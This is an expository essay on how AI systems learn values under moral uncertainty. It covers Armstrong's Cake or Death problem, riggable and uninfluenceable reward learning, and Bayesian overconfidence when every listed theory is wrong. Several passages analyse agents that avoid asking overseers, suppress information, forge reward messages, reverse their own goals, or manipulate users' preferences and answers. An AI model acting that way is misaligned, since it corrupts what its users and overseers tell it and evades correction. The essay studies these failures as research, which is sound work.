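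Szabo and Modgil prove that this can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires a machine to prefer one option to another if every theory ranks the first higher. In their example, FROBO is uncertain between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its effects, and two-level utilitarianism, which relies on useful rules where they are available.

| | Save the insulin | Save the patient |
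|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism: score | 1 | 0 |
| Act utilitarianism: credence | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: score | 4 | 3 |
| Two-level utilitarianism: credence | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Expected score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Saving the insulin is preferable under both theories, but FROBO saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is acceptable because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, the University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, although its departments admitted women at higher rates. This happened because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

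The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify FROBO's decision. The Berkeley totals differed because men and women applied to different departments, whereas FROBO evaluates both options with the same two theories. It scores the insulin mainly by the theory that gives low scores and the patient mainly by the one that gives high scores. If it used either set of credences for both options, it would save the insulin, by 2.2 to 1.2 or by about 3.6 to 2.6. If its forecasts about the insulin are unreliable, it should change the scores that depend on them, which might well lead it to save the patient for a better reason.

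Credences can vary with the situation without causing this problem, as long as they don't vary with the option. Szabo and Modgil imagine a digital assistant, PAL, planning a holiday for Sally. PAL reminds her that she usually prefers good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. She answers that sustainability matters more this time, because she will hardly be in the hotel, and chooses Malaga. PAL learns from this when each consideration matters to her. Szabo and Modgil call her preference for good-value hotels deontological. That label fits poorly, but the method would work for real duties too.

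### When the credence is about a person

PAL's task is to learn what Sally thinks, whereas most of the rules above are for someone who wants to know what is right, and this difference affects how well they work. If the original machine's credences describe what its user endorses, there is an 80% chance that she would think it wrong to cause one death to save 31. If the machine acts because the expected score is +2, it will probably be doing something she condemns.

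Hedging is also much less appealing when only the assistant is in doubt. Susan hedges because she herself is unsure about chimpanzees. If she had made up her mind and her assistant didn't know which view she held, she would certainly object to the compromise, because it is slightly wrong on either view. The assistant may still be right to choose it if she is unreachable and a serious mistake would be terrible, for the same reason that Jill prescribes the safe drug, but the compromise has no benefit if the assistant can ask her.

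To compare theories, the machine now needs to know only how much its user would mind each mistake, rather than how wrong an act is under each theory. She cares about her time and money whichever theory she holds, so a designer could measure a mistake by how much of either she would give up to prevent it. This provides a common unit that the theories lack. How much she would mind is still hard to measure, because a committed utilitarian may not know how much she would mind a killing if she were an absolutist.

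If 80% and 20% are shares of a population, the same sum describes a trade between people. Among 100 people, 80 lose 5 points each and 20 gain 30 each, for a total gain of 200. The class averages of Martinho and her co-authors should be read this way too, since their "morally uncertain" system actually combines the views of different commuters. Voting and bargaining make more sense here than they do for one person's doubts, because people with conflicting views can actually vote and bargain. The objection to fanaticism becomes that a theory supported by 1% of people should not decide for the other 99%, which is mostly how Szabo and his co-authors present it. That reasoning is weaker when the 1% is the chance of doing something terrible, so the median rule may be a reckless way to handle risk even if it settles disagreements fairly.

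If 0.8 and 0.2 are instead the weights in one person's blend of the two theories, and she chose them with the scores in mind, +2 is her verdict. Rescaling the scores or using a voting method would overrule her. Ecoffet and Lehman draw a similar distinction between their work and multi-objective reinforcement learning, which looks for good trade-offs among several goals. Someone with several goals wants to achieve all of them, whereas someone who divides her credence among theories thinks that only one may turn out to be true.

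## Whether the learner has a reason to ask

A machine that doesn't know which theory its user holds can often ask her. But if it maximizes its expected score, it will ask only when asking raises that score, and some natural ways of calculating the score count asking as a loss. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows this with a problem called Cake or Death.

An agent thinks two value functions are equally likely to be right. One gives a point for every cake the agent bakes, and the other gives a point for every death it causes. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which function is right. Asking loses it no points, and the answer removes its uncertainty.

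| Version | Asking or hearing | Not asking or hearing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges future acts by its present mixture of values | 1 | 1.5 |
| The agent judges each outcome by the function that is right in that world | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but the agent knows the programmer will say "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| The same, but the agent would hear that the moral option is the harder one | 1 | 1.5 |

The naive agent, in the top row, uses its present mixture of values, which makes a cake worth 0.5 and three deaths worth 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths and expects 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking the cake or causing the deaths, which averages 1, so it expects to lose half a point by asking. It knows that it would value the cake at a full point after hearing "cake", but it still counts the cake at 0.5 when deciding whether to ask.

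The corrected agent uses the formula

Value of act a = Σ P(w | a) × Σ P(u is right | w) × u(w)

where the first sum runs over worlds w, which include what the programmer says, and the second runs over value functions u. In the world where the programmer says "cake", the cake is worth 1. In the world where the programmer says "death", the deaths are worth 3. Asking is worth the average, 2, so the agent asks. The naive agent replaces P(u is right | w) with a probability that ignores the programmer's answer. Armstrong calls this a common formulation and warns that designers can easily make the mistake without noticing.

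The corrected agent's reason to ask is still rather weak. *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes* (2017) reproduces the same values in a logic program and then raises the reward for killing from 3 to 7. Killing without asking is now worth 3.5 and asking is worth 4, so the agent still gains only half a point by asking. More deaths would not change this, because all the agent risks by killing without asking is a missed cake. If asking reduced the reward by 0.6, the agent would kill without asking. If the cake function also took away a point for each death, killing without asking would be worth 0 on average, and asking would be worth 1.5 more than baking, the next best option. How strong a reason a machine has to ask before it does something terrible therefore depends on whether its hypotheses give the act a negative value or only a value of zero.

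### An answer the agent can foresee

The corrected agent can still go wrong if it works out in advance what the programmer will say. Suppose it knows that the answer would be "cake", but its credences change only when it hears the answer. If it asks, it will bake a cake worth 1. If it stays silent, its credences remain even and it can cause three deaths worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead make three cakes but cause only one death, asking would be worth 3 and silence 1.5, so it would give up almost 1.5 points to hear an answer it already knows.

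Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every value function u and every act a,

E[P(u is right) after a] = P(u is right)

The agent may expect its credences to change, but it must not be able to predict which way they will move on average. Asking a question whose answer it doesn't know satisfies this condition, because its credence in cake is equally likely to become 0 or 1, so the average is still 0.5. If the agent already knows the answer is cake, the condition requires it to have already changed its credence, so it bakes the cake whether or not it asks.

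The learner in the running example meets this condition. After the question at n = 3, its credence in the aggregation theory will be either 0.78 or 0.12. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each answer, is its starting credence of 0.5.

### Facts and values in the same sentence

The condition fails when one statement combines moral and factual information. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of another, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It thinks each is equally likely to be the moral option, so it plans to make whichever is easier and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it expects a reliable source to tell it that the moral option is the harder one. After hearing this, it would make one of the harder thing and get 1, which is less than 1.5. It would therefore rather not hear the statement, and might try to stop the source from speaking.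 If it instead expected to hear that the moral option was the easier one, it would be eager to listen, because it would then get 3.

The agent's credence in cake is 0.5 whether or not it hears the sentence, because it doesn't yet know which option is harder. The condition therefore detects nothing wrong. Armstrong strengthens it to cover credences that depend on any fact h:

E[P(u is right | h) after a] = P(u is right | h)

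If death turns out to be easier, hearing the sentence would reduce the agent's credence in death to 0. The stricter condition requires this conditional credence to be 0 even if the agent avoids hearing the sentence, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding it. Ordinary instructions often have this mixed form. For example, a user might tell a machine to follow her hospital's triage policy, and a machine that preferred one policy could avoid finding out which one the hospital had adopted.

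Armstrong's main result is that an agent which uses the corrected formula and meets the stricter condition cannot expect to gain by manipulating what it learns about values. Such an agent will not avoid free information, and it seeks information only to make better decisions. Armstrong was unsure how to build one, or whether the condition was too strict to be useful.

He therefore proposed another design, which makes an agent indifferent to a change in its values. When the agent switches from a value function u to another, v, its new score is

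v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not switch)

If the agent expects 1.5 from its present values, u, and 1 from a future of baking cakes under its new values, v, the switch gives it 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5, the same as before. Armstrong proves that the agent pursues u fully before the switch and v fully afterwards, and gains nothing by preventing or encouraging the switch. But it also has no reason to ask which values are right. An indifferent agent that is unsure whether to value cake or death would cause the three deaths immediately unless somebody told it not to in time.

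### Whether Bayes' rule already prevents the problem

Some readers of Armstrong's blog posts on the problem objected that a Bayesian agent cannot behave this way. The average of such an agent's possible future credences equals its present credence, a result known as conservation of expected evidence. One commenter on *Cake, or death!*, the post that introduced the problem, traced the mistake to the list of worlds, which includes only one where the agent doesn't ask. If each world also specified what the programmer would have said, an agent that knew the answer would know which world it was in, and the problem would disappear.

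Armstrong replied in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* that both sides were right. He imagines a child who suspects that any parent would forbid taking a cookie, so the child takes one without asking. Suppose the child values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having heard a "no" at 1, and taking it after a "no" at −1. The child's behaviour is then rational and breaks no law of probability. The fault is that the child's values depend on whether anyone has asked. Conservation of expected evidence applies only to facts that an agent's decisions cannot affect. For example, an agent cannot change its expected count of the pulsars in the galaxy last year, but a powerful enough agent could change its expected count for next year by destroying some.

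The objection therefore succeeds against a learner trying to discover a settled fact, such as which theory a person has held for years. It fails if the designer has defined the right values as whatever the user approves next, because the learner can affect what the user approves. It also fails when the user has no settled view. If she is torn between two theories, the wording of the learner's question may influence which one she adopts, and so change the fact the learner was trying to discover.

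Keeping the average fixed is not enough in such cases. Armstrong's later post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes an agent that builds a robot to rewire people at random to answer one way or the other. The agent cannot predict the answers, so its expected credences stay the same, but the answers no longer give any information about what people valued.

### Learners that avoid their parents

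*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two properties of a learning process. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot shift the average of what it will learn. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated.

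In one example, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide which side it plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal, so that it wants its own side to lose. Either way, it has an even chance of wanting white to win, so the reversal doesn't change the average. The agent reverses the goal because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's stricter condition would rule this out if we applied it to the result of the toss, since the reversal changes what the agent will want if the coin lands heads.

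The researchers also trained simulated agents on a small grid. Each agent represents a child who could become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Only one of the two careers counts, and the child learns which by walking to a parent and asking. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say.

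| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary learner | Its true score | Score with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both parents will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner makes a trip to get an answer that gives it no new information. In the second, it doesn't ask. Until someone answers, it counts the money at half its value and expects a score of 4.9.

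The learner with the fixed goal avoids both mistakes because its acts cannot change what counts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. This agent can write the reward itself. If its goal is instead the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it learns nothing about that reward by forging a message.

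People disagree about how often real systems would have these faults. A participant in the online discussion *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* thought a designer would have to go out of their way to write a learner with them. But Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process avoids this only if its designers decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking.

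### A hidden true utility function

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, make the right values part of the hidden state of the world. Their agent's goal is always to maximise the true ethical utility function, and it is uncertain only about what that function is. The agent cannot make this goal easier by avoiding an answer, and if it can predict the answer, it already has the corresponding belief about the function. In their version of Cake or Death, the agent asks before it acts.

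Abel and colleagues also tested a problem called Burning Room, in which a person sends a robot to fetch an object. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about the object or the robot. If the room is on fire, the short route has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object has a 5% chance of burning in the meantime. The robot loses half a point for asking. When there is no fire, it takes the short route without asking, because the answer wouldn't change its choice. When there is a fire, they conclude that the robot should ask.

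The figures they give support the opposite conclusion. They value the long route in a fire at 5.7 whatever she prefers, and the short route at 6.5 if she prefers the object. If the robot starts with even odds on her preference, and any discount for delay is ignored, asking is worth 5.6, so the robot should take the long route without asking. But the 5.7 seems to omit the 10-point penalty for a burnt object. With the penalty, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking is worth 5.35, so asking is narrowly better.

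Knoks and Slavkovik's objection that this agent behaves morally only by accident is hard to reconcile with the design, because the reward the agent maximises *is* the ethical utility function. They acknowledge that the design includes this function, which makes it meaningful to call the agent's acts right or wrong, and they list as a weakness that acting morally is the agent's only goal. The objection applies better to how the agent decides whether to ask a person. It asks only when her answer is worth more than the utility lost in getting it, and nothing in the model represents a duty to consult someone before killing people.

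The design also needs a correct account of how people's behaviour reveals their values. *Heroin model AI manipulates unmanipulatable reward* describes a machine that treats a person's preferences as a historical fact it cannot change, yet manipulates them in practice. The machine can force heroin on someone and then observe how strongly she seeks it. If it mistakes her craving for a preference she had all along, it will conclude that it gave her what she wanted. *The Specification Trap* (2025) also distinguishes being unsure which utility function a person has from being unsure whether she has one.

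### When the answer settles a whole theory

In Cake or Death, the answer affects one choice, but if the two value functions are ethical theories, it affects every choice on which they disagree. The machine from the earlier example, which can cause one death to prevent 31, has credence 0.8 in the penalty theory and 0.2 in the aggregation theory. Acting without asking has an expected score of +2. If the machine can get a reliable answer about which theory is right, it will refrain 80% of the time, scoring 0, and act 20% of the time, scoring 30, so asking has an expected score of +6.

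MacAskill and colleagues measure the value of moral information in the same way, as the expected choiceworthiness of deciding with it minus that of deciding without it. The value is positive only if the information might change what one does, and it grows with the stakes. Here it is 4 points for a single choice and 400 if the machine will face a hundred similar ones.

The incentive to avoid asking also grows. Suppose the machine knows that the answer would be the penalty theory but changes its credences only after hearing the answer. By not asking, it can keep acting and expect 200 points over a hundred choices. If it asks, it will refrain every time and score 0. A machine with this fault would have much more reason to avoid a general question about ethics than a question about one case.

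A learner that generalises from a few cases could also choose the cases that lead to the theory it prefers. Armstrong's example is the trolley problem, where people react differently to pulling a lever and to pushing someone in front of the trolley, although the two cases are formally similar. A learner that expected higher scores under the aggregation theory could ask only whether to pull the lever, and then apply a "yes" to pushing as well.

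Suppose, in the running example, that the machine can word the question at n = 3 so that people say "yes" 90% of the time whichever theory they hold. If it knows this but updates as though the wording were neutral, it expects its credence in the aggregation theory to rise from 0.5 to 0.71. If it accounted for the wording, a "yes" would not change its credence, so it would gain nothing by asking this way. Abel and colleagues identify the same fault in Armstrong's agents, which can predict what they will hear without drawing the moral conclusion that the prediction supports. Choosing questions for their expected information gain would remove the machine's preference for a particular answer, but the machine would still misread answers to badly worded questions.

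Even a neutral question can have effects that the user doesn't intend. Abel and colleagues list as an open problem how a machine might apply what it learns in one scenario to a different one. Someone who approves of pulling the lever may not realise that the machine will treat her answer as evidence about organ transplants or wartime bombing. The machine could tell her which other decisions her answer would change and let her object before it acts on any of them.

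## When every theory on the list is wrong

Even with good questions and honest answers, a learner can choose only among the theories its designer listed. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them describes how the data arose. The learner cannot detect this by applying Bayes' rule, because the rule always divides a total credence of 1 among the listed theories, so any credence one theory loses goes to the others.

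If one theory is less bad than the rest, the learner will usually end up giving it most of its credence. A model can get a high probability "simply because the alternatives are worse", in the words of *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026). Suppose a person says "yes" to 90% of a machine's questions. One theory predicts a "yes" 40% of the time and the other 42%. Both predict badly, but if they start at even odds, the odds in favour of the second reach about 57 to 1 after 100 answers and 3,300 to 1 after 200.

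### Why credence runs to an extreme

A learner choosing between two equally bad theories may not stay undecided. Suppose a person says "yes" half the time, and one theory predicts 40% while the other predicts 60%. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the Bayes factor therefore moves up or down by the same amount after every answer, as if a coin toss decided the direction.

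This is a random walk. Its average position stays at the start, but its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The learner is more than 99% sure of one theory once one kind of answer leads the other by 12. The typical lead is about 10 after 100 answers and about 100 after 10,000, so leads below 12 become rare.

The theories in the running example are much further apart. Suppose the machine's list contains only the aggregation theory and absolutism, and the person accepts neither. She thinks it is permissible to cause one death to prevent 20 only if the person who would die has agreed to take the risk. Each case the machine describes has an even chance of including such an agreement, but neither theory takes agreement into account. With a 10% error rate, aggregation predicts a "yes" 90% of the time and absolutism 10%, so each answer changes the odds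 ninefold, and a lead of 3 answers is enough for 99% confidence.

| Answers | Runs ending above 99% for one theory (40% against 60%) | Runs ending above 99% for one theory (10% against 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 34% |
| 100 | 27% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 98% |

The learner also doesn't settle on one theory. If it has just become 99% sure of the 40% theory, it has about a 45% chance of becoming 99% sure of the 60% theory at some point in the next 1,000 answers. Its arithmetic is correct throughout. If one of the two theories had to be true, a lead of 12 would be strong evidence for the leading theory.

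Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse the 40% and 60% case as a puzzle about a fair coin and two false theories of its bias. They also change the 40% theory to 42%, which makes it slightly less wrong than its rival. Credence will eventually settle on the 42% theory, but each answer shifts the log odds towards it by only 0.007 on average, while a single answer moves them by about 0.36 in one direction or the other. After 1,000 tosses, the worse theory has more than 99% of the credence in 14.8% of runs. The chance of this stays above 1% until more than 11,600 tosses, far more answers than any user would give. Yang and Zhu found no such problem when both theories err in the same direction, as 40% and 42% do.

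### Free parameters and evolutionary trees

Letting theories adapt to the person through adjustable parameters may not avoid the problem. Yang and Zhu show that it depends on what the adjusted theories predict. In one of their examples, the data are measurements with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two models estimate the mean from the data, but one assumes a standard deviation of 2 and the other about 0.62. Both estimate the mean correctly and are equally wrong about the spread, yet in large data sets one of them receives nearly all the credence.

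The outcome is different if the best-fitting versions of two models coincide. Suppose the true mean is 0, and one model restricts it to negative values while the other restricts it to positive values. Both models' estimates will be very close to 0. Even with very large data sets, the credence in each model varies from one data set to another, but it does not have to be extreme. Yang and Zhu consider this less serious, since anyone who looks at the estimates can see that they are nearly the same. For a value learner, letting k vary does not help with a person who cares about consent, because consent is not part of the threshold theory at any value of k.

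Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses in biology can give a hypothesis too high a probability. Biologists infer how species are related by comparing their DNA, with each possible family tree as a hypothesis. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind, on five species of great apes, gave one tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Near-certain results are now so common that many biologists print the probability of a branch only when it is below 100%. Some of these probabilities must be too high, because the same data can make conflicting trees nearly certain under different assumptions about how DNA evolves.

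In one simulation, Yang and Zhu made four species split from a common ancestor at the same moment, so none of the three trees on the list was right. They also let some positions in the DNA evolve faster than others, while the analysis assumed a single rate. One tree got more than 99% of the credence in 8% of data sets with the shortest sequences and 97% of those with the longest. In another simulation, the true tree was on the list, but the assumption about rates was still wrong. A false tree got more than 99% of the credence in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 positions and 16.6% of those with 10,000. More data made the error more common over this range, although still more data could make it rarer.

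The simulations show that misspecification can produce false certainty about trees, but not how much of the certainty in published trees comes from it, because nobody knows the true tree. Another explanation is that neighbouring positions in DNA do not evolve independently, so the data contain less information than the models assume. Yang and Zhu doubt this, because the stretches of DNA where positions should be most independent give even more extreme results. A value learner could have both problems, since a user's answers are not independent if she repeats herself to seem consistent.

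### What makes overconfidence worse

Oelrich and colleagues looked for the same false certainty in economics and neuroscience. Smets and Wouters had compared nine versions of a model of the American economy, one of which got a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues drew 1,000 new data sets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, one version got a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. Smets and Wouters seem to have been unimpressed by their own result, since they carried on with a version whose probability was 0.01. In a study of how three brain regions process speech, the original data made it practically certain which region the sound entered first, but some of the resampled data sets made a different region just as certain.

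To find the causes, Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log Bayes factor of two linear regressions would vary between data sets from the same source. If both models assume the same noise variance σ², the result is

Var(log B) = (σ\*² ÷ σ²) × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ÷ σ² + ½ (σ\*² ÷ σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here σ\*² is the true noise variance, μ₁ and μ₂ are the models' best predictions, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models do not share. The Bayes factor is therefore least stable when the models' best predictions are very different, when much of their flexibility is not shared, and when both underestimate the noise. The formula does not include how wrong the models are, although very wrong models can differ more from each other.

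A short list of ethical theories could easily have all three features. Aggregation and absolutism differ about as sharply as two theories can, and many theories have parameters that their rivals lack. If the designer also sets the error rate too low, each answer counts for too much. Raising the assumed rate from 10% to 30% would double the lead needed for 99% confidence, from 3 to 6. The formula applies only to regression, but it gives some reason to prefer a continuous range of values to a few isolated theories, because neighbouring values make similar predictions.

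### When Bayes' rule misses the best theory

In the examples so far, the learner eventually settles on the least wrong theory. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a case where this seems not to happen. They simulated data in which an outcome depended on four variables, then compared regression models that used from zero to 50 variables. The list included the best model, which used the right four variables.

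The models were wrong only in assuming the same amount of noise everywhere. About half the simulated points had no noise and lay exactly where the best model predicted. These easy points led Bayes' rule to shift credence to models with many irrelevant variables, which made bad, overconfident predictions. Bayes' rule recovered only in very large samples, and needed more data when the list included models with up to 100 variables. When the noise was constant, Bayes' rule performed excellently with either list.

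This happens because Bayes' rule scores models by the probability they gave to what actually happened. A mixture of many bad models can score better than the best single model but can be much worse at predicting the average outcome, which is what Grünwald and van Ommen wanted to know.

The paper calls its setup "evilly chosen" and says that researchers still need to find out whether such failures occur in real data. But the setup's false assumption, a flat 10% error rate, is an ordinary one. A person who never makes mistakes on easy moral questions but often does on hard ones violates it in much the same way. The damage would probably be limited with two theories, but the risk would be greater for a learner with dozens of flexible ones.

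Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

credence after ∝ credence before × likelihood<sup>η</sup>

SafeBayes raises the likelihood to a power η when it updates. With η at 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η at 0 the learner ignores the evidence. SafeBayes sets η by testing how well different values would have predicted each observation from the ones before it. In one illustration it set η to about 0.4. It did far better than ordinary Bayes when the noise assumption was wrong and only slightly worse when the assumption was right.

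In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) reviews this repair and many others. He points out that collecting more data reduces the influence of a prior but generally does not reduce the effect of a wrong model. He also explains that when no model is true, Bayesian credences can be understood as the ones that best balance closeness to the prior against closeness to the data, where the log-likelihood measures closeness to the data. Someone who accepts that measure can still use the credences, though not as probabilities that the theories are true.

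The logarithm also makes the result fragile, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability a model assigns to an observed answer approaches zero. A few odd answers can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Many of the newer methods in Jewson's review replace the logarithm with a gentler penalty, but that penalty has no natural scale and needs separate calibration. Jewson doubts that even very complex models can rule out misspecification.

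### A push the robot cannot explain

Robotics researchers met this problem early in value learning. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a robot arm carrying a cup past a person. She pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot's possible objectives include the distance to the table but not the distance to people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little nearer the table, so the robot concludes that she wants the cup lower. If it trusts this conclusion, it may also have less reason to defer to her next push.

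Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to estimate whether any of the robot's objectives explains the push. If she had wanted to lower the cup, she could have pushed straight down, which would have taken less force than pushing sideways. The robot calculates the smallest push, u\*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and compares it with the actual push, u:

β = d ÷ 2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

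where d is the number of joint forces she can affect, 7 for this arm. If the smallest push has size 3 in some unit and hers has size 3.1, β is about 5.7. If hers has size 5, β is about 0.2, which suggests that she wanted something else. The robot turns β into a probability that the push was relevant to its objectives, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower the probability, the less it learns.

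The researchers tested this on 12 people aged 18 to 30, ten of them with technical backgrounds. Each person corrected the robot in four tasks, two in which the arm carried the cup too high and two in which it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of error, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Everyone used both the new method and one that learned from every push, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

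| | Robot knows the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the new method (p = 0.001) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted or understood it. This makes sense, because a robot that learns nothing from a push avoids a new mistake without fixing the old one. The researchers showed participants the behaviour to teach, so the study measured how well the robot learned an assigned goal, not the participants' own values.

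*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to complete demonstrations. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights on three features, each at nine levels of noise. If even the best combination needed a lot of noise to explain a demonstration, the robot treated its list as inadequate. Twelve people guided the arm away from a laptop, which its features covered, and ten of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. Its confidence was low when people kept the arm away from their bodies, which its features did not cover.

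The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. When participants were in a different position, some of their routes around their own bodies also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was what mattered. Likewise, if the only people who consent to a risk in a learner's cases are old, a learner that represents age but not consent may conclude that its user values the young more. Bobu and colleagues also point out that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong choice rule. Some participants demonstrated a known objective in a natural way that the robot's model treated as clumsy, and the robot needed several demonstrations to recognise what they wanted.

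Recent work in robotics has robots ask people for more information instead of learning less from what they have. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a person who demonstrates how to carry coffee and passes a laptop at varying distances. The distance may vary because she doesn't care about the laptop, or because she was concentrating on the cup. The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which of them it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulation and a user study, this recovered people's objectives better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which behaviours a person should compare. Both methods can find a feature the person forgot to show, but only if the designer included it in the list of candidate features they start from.

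*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) deals with the choice rule instead. It proposes learning how behaviour reveals goals from cases where the goals are already known, because inference can be very sensitive to a wrong assumption about behaviour. For ethical theories, this would require a group of people whose theories were already reliably known, and the questionnaires that sort users into theories are not nearly good enough to provide one.

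### Adding "none of these"

An obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis that none of the theories is right, but this hypothesis has no likelihood because it doesn't predict anything.

A designer can make the "none of these" hypothesis predict a "yes" half the time, which happens to be correct in the example with the 40% and 60% theories. If all three hypotheses start with equal credence and the person says "yes" to 50 of 100 questions, "none of these" ends with 79% of the credence. A fairer version would treat every rate of "yes" from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand. After the same 100 answers, its credence falls slightly, from one third to 32%, but it reaches 99% if the person says "yes" to 200 of 400 questions.

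The coin-toss version also fails to detect an unlisted theory that resembles a listed one. Suppose a person's own view agrees with aggregation in 80% of cases. She contradicts aggregation twice as often as a 10% error rate would predict, but aggregation still predicts her answers better than a coin toss does. In the long run, the learner would favor "none of these" over aggregation only if aggregation matched fewer than 73% of her answers.

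In their version of this hypothesis, Bobu and colleagues assume that an irrelevant push changes the robot's path at random around its current course. The designer must choose the typical size of these changes. If it is set far too small or far too large, the robot learns from every push and never detects that its list is inadequate. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to set the size and used pushes whose purpose they knew. A value learner would need similar examples of people who hold none of its theories, and it may still fail to recognise such people if they differ from the examples.

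### Learning more slowly

Lowering the learning rate makes the random walk take smaller steps. With η at 0.4, the share of runs in which the learner is more than 99% sure of either the 40% or the 60% theory after 100 answers falls from 27% to 0.4%, but after 10,000 answers the share is still 77%. A lower fixed learning rate therefore delays false certainty but doesn't prevent it. It also means that a person whose theory is on the list has to answer two and a half times as many questions before the learner reaches the same confidence.

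SafeBayes can adjust the rate as data arrive, which is an advantage over a fixed rate. But a single rate may not suit a list whose theories are wrong to different degrees. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) tested a related method, which uses the probability that a model would produce data *close* to those observed. The data came from two groups whose shapes the model got wrong, and the task was to find the number of groups. The method worked when the model was equally wrong about both groups, but when it was more wrong about one, the method added extra groups to account for that one's data.

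### Weighting theories by their predictions

Another approach, which statisticians call stacking, replaces credences with mixture weights chosen to best predict answers the learner has not yet used. An equal mixture of the 40% and 60% theories predicts a "yes" half the time, which matches the true rate, so stacking would settle near equal weights as answers accumulated. Oelrich and colleagues mention it as a promising alternative because it does not have to concentrate on one model in large samples.

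These weights describe which mix of the theories predicts best. Equal weights do not mean that the person is equally likely to hold either theory, or that she blends them. A machine would misread the weights if it used them as credences when deciding whether to cause a death. A mixture also can't predict a rate outside the range of the theories on the list. If she said "yes" 90% of the time, stacking would put all the weight on the 60% theory, and its prediction would still be 30 percentage points too low.

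A comparison of predictions can at least show that the evidence does not strongly favour either theory. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* proposes treating the log-likelihood of each observation under each model as data, then estimating each model's average and its uncertainty. Suppose the person says "yes" to 5,050 of 10,000 questions. Bayes' rule favours the 60% theory by about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. The average difference in log-likelihood is 0.004 per answer, with a standard error of 0.004, which is weak evidence that the 60% theory predicts her better. This result is much more sensible than the Bayesian odds, but a designer would still need to look at each theory's average to see that both predict her badly.

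### Testing predictions on fresh answers

A learner can also check whether its favourite theory predicts the person well, regardless of how its rivals do, but it should use fresh answers. If it has become 99% sure of the 60% theory after 100 answers, at least 56 of them must have been "yes". Someone with a 60% chance of saying "yes" each time would give 56 or fewer in about a quarter of such sets, so the answers that misled the learner also make the theory look acceptable.

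The next 100 answers will contain about 50 yeses. A test that wrongly rejects a true theory no more than 5% of the time would reject the theory that predicts 60% yeses in about 62% of runs with 100 new answers, and in about 99% with 400. The test needs far fewer answers when a theory makes bold predictions. For example, the learner might be sure of aggregation when the person who cares about consent says "no" to five of the next ten questions. Aggregation with a 10% error rate would produce five or more noes less than 0.2% of the time.

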